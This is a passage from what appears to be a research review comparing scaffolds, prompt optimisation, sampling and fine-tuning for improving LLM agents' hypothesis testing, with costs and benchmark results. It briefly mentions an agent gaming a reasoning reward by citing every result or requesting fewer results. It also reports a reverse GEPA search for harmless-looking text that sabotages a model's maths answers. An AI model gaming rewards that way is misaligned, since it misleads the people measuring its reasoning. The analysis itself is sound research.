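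The steep decline in pass^k shows that the agents are too unreliable for a laboratory that can't check their answers. The decline is roughly what one would expect from agents that succeed about half the time, so it adds no separate evidence of bad reasoning. It does show that the failures were not confined to a few impossible tasks, because an agent that always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest would keep an average pass^k of 50% however many attempts it made. But the team took the replayed traces only from tasks with success rates between 20% and 80%. If the curves cover the same tasks, they leave out the ones the agents solved most reliably.

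### A registry for hypotheses

According to the paper's limitations section, the study left out more elaborate scaffolds, and its scores show what minimal ones achieve. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that "scaffold engineering alone cannot repair" the failures. One untested option is the hypothesis sampling that GX-Chen and colleagues used in the blicket game, in which a program discards refuted rules. The idea is much older than language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam stored competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose and ran experiments to tell them apart, and revised their probabilities.

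*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol in July 2026, which gives a language model a similar kind of record. The agent must enter each hypothesis in a registry with a probability and a testable prediction. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and if the evidence comes from a calculation or analysis, it must also certify that the result is trustworthy. The agent can mark a hypothesis "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or higher and "refuted" only at 0.2 or lower. It can shelve hypotheses that it can't settle, and nobody can delete an entry.

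In the evaluation, an agent using GPT-5.5 had to work out which crystal structures a fixed simulation program favors for a family of compounds, and why. In one run, the agent proposed that a difference in ion size could produce an ordered structure, and gave this idea a probability of 0.45. After two tests, it raised the probability to 0.83, and it later included the idea in its final rule. The increase corresponds to 7.8 decibans of evidence, but the protocol doesn't calculate this weight. The agent chooses the new probability itself, so it can still overreact or underreact to a result. It also judges whether its own evidence is trustworthy.

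The comparison agent with a planner spent 83% of its classified steps on tests but never recorded a change of belief. Its instructions did not ask it to write down its beliefs. The agent with the protocol usually recorded a change of belief after attaching evidence. This difference is partly built into the measurement, because each use of the evidence tool that changed a probability automatically counted as a belief update. There were also only three runs of each kind.

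The protocol produces better records, which let a researcher see when a hypothesis entered the investigation and which result changed its probability. But the paper doesn't compare the quality of the two agents' answers, so it provides no evidence that the records led to better science. It is also worrying that no hypothesis with an initial probability above 0.7 ended below 0.5. The paper acknowledges that the agent may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured severely enough, which would be confirmation bias.

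Results under the protocol also depend on the base model. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and settled all of them, while GPT-5.4-mini proposed 6.7 and left 36% open. GPT-4.1 proposed 4.0, and in one of its three runs it did the calculations but never linked the results to a hypothesis.

### Hypotheses that make predictions

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, provide the evidence on results that the registry study lacks. Their system, published in September 2026, stores each hypothesis as a *structural causal model*, which consists of a graph of what affects what and an equation for each effect. Such a hypothesis predicts a number for any experiment, so the system can compare it directly with the result. EvoSCM normally keeps about six of them and repeats these steps:

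1. The agent picks an experiment for which the hypotheses predict very different results.
2. It records each prediction before running the experiment.
3. It compares the predictions with the result and describes in words what each hypothesis got wrong.
4. It revises the hypotheses by adding or removing a cause, changing an equation or adjusting a number.
5. It checks the revised hypotheses against all earlier results and discards those that fail.

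In one task, the agent had to find out how three genes affect one another. After four observations, it favoured the hypothesis that gene B activates gene C over the correct one, that B suppresses C. It then chose experiments for which the two hypotheses predicted different results. In two of them, the measured activities were 1.6 and 115. The favoured hypothesis had predicted 6.7 and 25, and the correct one had predicted 0.6 and 78. After 16 observations, the agent switched to the correct hypothesis. Most of the Corral traces lacked this kind of revision after a refutation.

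Zhao and colleagues tested EvoSCM on DiscoverPhysics, a set of 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. The baseline was the benchmark's own agent, which also proposes hypotheses and runs experiments. The success rate is the share of single attempts that solved a world, and the explanation score measures how well the agent described the mechanism.

| Model | Success, baseline | Success, EvoSCM | Explanation, baseline | Explanation, EvoSCM |
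|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0% | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 38% | 40% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 56% | 52% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% | 44% | 64% | 79% |

EvoSCM helped every model without changing its weights. Success improved much less for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, perhaps because it already does some of this work without help. But its average prediction error also fell, by a factor of nearly eight, and it ran about a third fewer experiments. Having both an explanation score and a prediction error is useful because an answer can do well on one and badly on the other. In Chauhan's small test with altered physical laws, six of 20 gradable answers predicted new data well but stated the wrong law, and three stated the right law but predicted badly.

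The gains extended to other sciences. On 45 simulated gene networks, the share the agent recovered exactly rose from 28% to 70% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from 19% to 77% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In a search for materials with specified properties, EvoSCM had the highest hit rate on all 14 tasks.

### Which parts of EvoSCM mattered

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system, apparently with GPT-5.5, since the score for the full system is the same.

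| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full EvoSCM | 75% |
| Agent rewrites hypotheses freely instead of making specific edits | 71% |
| Agent doesn't check revised hypotheses against earlier results | 67% |
| Agent doesn't record predictions in advance | 63% |
| One hypothesis instead of several | 63% |
| Hypotheses in ordinary prose | 48% |
| Random experiments | 47% |
| Baseline agent | 52% |

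When its hypotheses were written in prose, the system did no better than the baseline. Listing beliefs may do little to improve an agent's answers unless something turns each belief into a definite prediction. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol also stores its hypotheses as prose in a registry, but its crystal problems are different enough that the result may not carry over. Choosing experiments at random also removed the whole benefit, so keeping good records did not help when the tests were uninformative.

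Zhao and colleagues' results show that a scaffold can have a large effect on hypothesis-driven work, which is enough to reject the general claim that only the base model matters. But all the tasks were simulations, and Zhao and colleagues both developed EvoSCM and ran the comparisons. In the gene task, both hypotheses belonged to a published set of possible mechanisms, so the agent didn't have to think of a new kind of cause. The results also don't show that EvoSCM would fix the failures Ríos-García and colleagues observed, because Zhao and colleagues didn't run it on Corral, where it would have to express the presence of an ion or the structure of a molecule as a causal model.

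A simpler kind of guidance may also help. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) had agents investigate how several variables were related. Without guidance, they often settled on their first hypothesis and interpreted new evidence as support for it. They benefited from a structured procedure modelled on how teachers help students, but still struggled to work out exact quantitative relationships.

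### Newer models and the untested alternative

Nobody seems to have repeated the Corral study with newer models. The newest of the three models it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025 and was the most likely to revise a belief after a refutation. Neither of the later studies reports how often its agents ignored evidence. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's much better baseline on DiscoverPhysics suggests that newer models need less help, at least in reaching the right answer.

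Ríos-García and colleagues recommend training but didn't test it, so their study can't show that it would work where scaffolds fail. They suggest using Corral's tasks to reward good reasoning as well as correct answers. That reward would need a better measure than the share of traces in which the agent ignores evidence, because an agent could improve that score by mentioning every result or requesting fewer results.

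The closest attempt to train a scientific agent is *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), which trains an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from published papers without seeing the originals. The tasks cover 310 figures from 100 papers, and another agent scores each attempt against a list of criteria for that figure. Human experts rated Faraday's work above that of Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but this result applies only to attempts where the scoring agent had already judged Faraday to be better. The reward depends on the quality of the replication, so Faraday could earn it without becoming more willing to revise a hypothesis. Hartmann and colleagues used a reward for informative questions, which is closer to what Ríos-García and colleagues propose, but only for Twenty Questions.

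## What each route costs and how dependable it is

A developer who wants a model to handle evidence better can build an inference-time procedure around it or fine-tune it, and the choice depends on cost and reliability as well as scores. The procedure adds tokens, model calls and waiting time to every use. Fine-tuning requires data, computing and checking before the first use, and the developer has to repeat that work when a newer base model replaces the old one.

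### When training pays for itself

If both routes work equally well, the number of uses after which training becomes cheaper is

N = training cost / (cost per use with the procedure − cost per use after training)

In Twenty Questions, ASIG, which trains a model to ask informative questions, had almost the same average success as BED-LLM, which calculates the best question at every turn, so their computing times can be compared directly. Hartmann and colleagues found that BED-LLM took at least 25 times as long per game. If a game with the trained model takes 1 unit of computing time, using that model saves at least 24 units per game.

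The paper doesn't report how much compute training used, but its settings allow a rough estimate. Each of the 40 training passes began with 100 practice games of up to 20 questions, which provide up to 2,000 starting points. From each one, the model played eight continuations of up to three turns. That makes up to 48,000 turns, equivalent to 2,400 full games. Including the practice games, one pass uses about 2,500 units of compute, and 40 passes use 100,000. If calculating the information-gain reward takes as much compute per starting point as a BED-LLM turn, the 20 passes that used this reward add 50,000 units. If updating the weights doubles the total, training uses 300,000 units and N is 12,500 games. With the ratio of about six implied by Choudhury and colleagues' timings, N would be 60,000.

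Staff time can cost more than computing. Hartmann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the list of 1,000 training targets and then reviewed it by hand. If a unit costs a tenth of a cent, making the computing $300, and staff time for data, settings and checks costs $5,000, then N is 5,300 / 0.024, or about 221,000 games. A research group that plays a few thousand games is better off with the slow procedure, while a public service with millions of users is probably better off training.

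### The token cost of an instruction

An instruction takes much less compute than BED-LLM, but it can make a model write more. The table shows how many tokens models in thinking mode generated per turn in Jhaveri and colleagues' number-rule game.

| Model | No extra instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,088 | 1,716 | 2,143 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1,179 | 1,332 | 1,192 |
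| Qwen3-32B | 1,030 | 1,450 | 1,472 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 958 | 1,073 | 1,211 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,758 | 1,465 | 2,277 |

The Think-in-Opposites instruction made Qwen3-32B write 41% more per turn, but the model also solved 49 of 80 episodes instead of 33. With the instruction, it used about 5% fewer tokens per solved episode, calculated by dividing tokens by success rate. The episodes it solved took an average of 6.4 turns, compared with 10.8 without the instruction. The token counts exclude the instruction itself, which the model has to read each time.

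Cost is a weak reason to train a short instruction into a model that reasons at length. Fine-tuning a model on the tests it wrote when prompted is unlikely to save much here, because the trained model learned to reproduce the reasoning as well as the tests and should write about as many tokens as the prompted one. At 1,450 tokens each, the 72,000 training examples for the 32B model would also contain about 104 million tokens.

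### Falling prices and replaced models

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, September 2026). Some prices have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

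A general drop in computing prices raises the break-even number, N, because the saving per game shrinks while staff costs stay the same. After a 13-fold drop, the training run in the example would need only $23 of computing, but each game would save less than a fifth of a cent. With staff costs still at $5,000, N would rise from 221,000 games to 2.7 million. If computing were the only cost, N would not change, because training and use would become cheaper together.

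Prices also keep falling after the developer has paid for training. If people play n games a year and the saving per game shrinks steadily by a factor of 13 each year, the total saving, however long the model stays in use, is

n × saving per game today / ln 13

This is about 39% of one year's saving at today's prices. In the example, a service with fewer than about 570,000 games a year would never recover the $5,300 it spent.

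The assumption is somewhat harsh, because Epoch AI's trend describes the price of a given level of performance, and users get much of the benefit by switching to newer models. But getting that benefit means replacing models more often, and weights trained for one model don't fit another. A developer who fine-tunes has to train again after each switch, whereas a prompt or an external program can usually be tried on the new model the same day.

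### Which models outsiders can train

Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model with downloadable weights if its licence permits it. The Qwen and Gemma models in many of the experiments above have downloadable weights. According to news reports, so do Mistral's Large 4 (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, The Next Web, October 2026) and Amazon's Ergo (*Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, The Rundown AI, December 2026).

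Prompts and scaffolds need only ordinary access to a model. The strongest public models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, don't have public weights, so outsiders can fine-tune them only if the developer offers this as a service, and they can't take the fine-tuned model elsewhere. Choosing a trainable model can mean starting from a weaker one. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, though Ergo cost a tenth as much.

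### Automatic prompt improvement against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually reduces each attempt at a problem to a single number. The record of the attempt contains much more, such as error messages and the documents a search missed. GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, uses this record in four steps.

1. The program picks a prompt from its pool, favouring those that hold the best score on many of the validation problems.
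2. It runs the prompt on three training problems and collects the model's output, the scores and any written feedback.
3. A language model reads this material and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same three problems, the program tests it on all the validation problems and adds it to the pool.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared this program with GRPO, using Qwen3-8B. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that scores a group of answers to the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. It used 24,000 rollouts, or scored attempts, for each task.

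| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Finding evidence for claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Protecting private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
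| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average and GRPO 3.7. Over whole runs, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO. The abstract's figure of up to 35 times fewer counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its best IFBench prompt.

Some of GEPA's lead probably came from poor starting prompts. One contained only an instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version included the instruction to search for whatever the first search had missed. Instructions can supply this kind of information quickly, but they add less in competition mathematics, where the task is already clear and GRPO did better. GRPO barely improved results on HotpotQA and made them slightly worse on IFBench, which suggests that its training was too short or badly tuned.

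Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), who include GEPA's first author, gave reinforcement learning far more resources in a later study, *Learning, Fast and Slow*. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the output of computer code (CodeIO) and to check claims that need several pieces of evidence (HoVer-hard), using a different reinforcement learning algorithm from GRPO. The table gives percentage accuracy.

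| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA prompt | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA first, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| The two in alternation | 43.7 | 22.9 |

Here training clearly beat prompting. The CodeIO model had used about 280,000 rollouts by this point, roughly 12 times as many as GRPO had in the earlier comparison. The tasks also differed, but together the two studies suggest that improving the prompt works better than training until rollouts are plentiful. Starting with a good prompt made no difference after long training, but updating the prompt throughout training did help. This combination reached reinforcement learning's best score on both tasks with about half as many rollouts.

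Very small budgets are a problem for GEPA as well. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) tested several prompt optimizers on five newer open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B. GEPA raised the average score on seven benchmarks only from 59.0 to 59.9, while the paper's own method, BudgetAPO, reached 63.5. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) recommends improving the prompt in a single round from a fixed set of past attempts when the budget is small, and searching repeatedly when it is larger.

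Improving prompts is also inexpensive. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 to run GEPA on all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, which raised the model's average score from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0, so they gave about three-quarters of the gain from prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

### Sampling against reinforcement learning

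Another way to avoid training is to sample answers differently. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose *power sampling*, which favours answers that the model itself considers probable as a whole. It gives each complete answer y a weight of

p(y)^α, with α = 4

Suppose a model can begin an answer with A or B. A leads to one complete answer, with probability 0.4, and B leads to three, with probability 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling begins with B 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature sharpens each choice of token separately, which raises this to 84%. Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of complete answers, so it begins with A 84% of the time. Real questions have too many possible answers to list, so the program approximates power sampling. It repeatedly has the model rewrite its answer from a random point, then uses the probabilities to decide whether to keep the new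 version.

The table shows percentage scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO trained it only on mathematics.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and did better in coding. But lowering the temperature, which needs no extra tokens, produced 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained in mathematics. Gaining the other 6 took 8.84 times as many tokens per question as ordinary sampling. One pass of GRPO over 7,500 training problems, with 16 answers to each, generates 120,000 answers. Not counting weight updates, that equals the extra computation power sampling uses on about 15,300 questions.

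*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the main result and found smaller gains on a model that had already had reinforcement learning. Power sampling has done much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature scored 71.1%, power sampling 73.5% and reinforcement learning 84.4%. On AIME 2024, they scored 10.0%, 9.6% and 23.1%, respectively. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that ended without an answer.

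Sampling many answers looks better, provided that something can recognise a correct one. On 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B solved 10.3% in one attempt and the trained version solved 19.8%. With 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model found at least one right answer for 61.6% of problems and the trained model for 61.4%, so the advantage of training disappeared. Without a checker, the extra samples helped much less. In Zhang and colleagues' main run, the untrained model's most common answer out of 16 was right for 16.7% of problems, while a single answer from the trained model was right for 19.3%.

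Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that the trained models' reasoning paths were all available to the base models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies that a model in standard training can't learn from a problem it never solves, and that a suitable sequence of problems can take it beyond what the base model could do. For a developer, this dispute matters less than whether a checker exists. A program can test code or a proof, but testing scientific hypotheses may require a new experiment for each one.

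### Wording and chance

Small changes in wording can have large effects. When Zhang and colleagues made the untrained Qwen3-4B begin each answer with "Alright", as the trained version does, its score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. Beginning with "Alright, I" gave 11.6%. Inserting "Wait", which the trained model also uses often, by a fixed rule lowered the score to 4.5%.

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking text that lowers accuracy, and found a more extreme case. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number, so the model may still have solved many of the problems. Ordinary prompts are unlikely to be this fragile, because this one came from a deliberate search, but few people would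 have predicted the effect from reading it.

Training doesn't remove this sensitivity, as some of Gupta and colleagues' models showed when a hint moved to the end of the prompt.

Scores also vary when the same model repeats the same test. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the untrained model scored between about 8.2% and 10.3% on the 120 AIME problems, and the trained one between 20.4% and 23.3% on the 30 from 2025. The difference between "Alright" and "Alright, I" could therefore be chance. In Twenty Questions, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.9 points for ASIG and 3.8 for BED-LLM. These runs seem to be repeated tests of one trained model per size, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. Average scores are also a poor guide to pass^k, the chance that several attempts all succeed.

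### Damage to other abilities

Fine-tuning can weaken abilities that the training didn't target, though the losses vary greatly. They were negligible for ASIG and small for Jhaveri and colleagues' models, but Karan and Du report that Phi-3.5-mini's coding score fell from 21.3% to 13.4% after GRPO training on mathematics. When asked to select the strings that start with a given prefix, the trained model wrote code that looked for the prefix twice in a row. Its mathematics score rose by only 0.6 points, so the training may have gone badly.

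Reinforcement learning can also reduce a model's ability to learn later tasks. Tiwari and colleagues used it to train a model on mathematics and then on HoVer-hard. The model's accuracy on the second task fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A model that had alternated between training and prompt improvement learned the second task almost as well as the original model did. The collapse is not inevitable, because when the first task was physics, the model trained only with reinforcement learning reached 19.9%, against 24.2% for the alternating method. But it is a serious risk for developers who plan to correct a series of reasoning errors in the same model.

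Prompts can also make a model less accurate. Raj and colleagues found that fine-tuning against stereotypes largely preserved accuracy on three reasoning tests, while adding one worked example to the prompt lowered accuracy on a test of everyday cause and effect in two of their three models. But a prompt affects only the requests that include it, so a developer can leave it out of others.

Training has an advantage when the new task resembles the old one. Jhaveri and colleagues' trained 32B model also used its new habit on the blicket task without help, whereas someone had to know that the Think-in-Opposites prompt was needed there and reword it.

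### Inspecting and undoing a change

A user can read a prompt and delete a sentence that causes trouble. GEPA's prompts for protecting private details, for example, contain rules to replace names, dates and places with general terms. But a readable prompt can still have an effect that nobody expects, as the trivia example shows.

Changes to weights are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues let the untrained Qwen3-4B write most of each answer but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the substitutions were ordinary wording changes, and conspicuous words such as "Wait" made up under 3%. The researchers could find the useful changes but couldn't describe them with a rule.

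A developer who has kept the original weights can easily undo a whole training run. Hartmann and colleagues trained an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that a developer can detach. Removing one unwanted effect while keeping the rest is harder, and usually requires more training and another round of checks. Combining fine-tuning with prompting adds to the difficulty because the weights and the prompt come to depend on each other. Tiwari and colleagues' jointly trained model scored 21.2% on HoVer-hard with its own prompt, 17.9% with a prompt written for the untrained model, and 11.6% with the original prompt.
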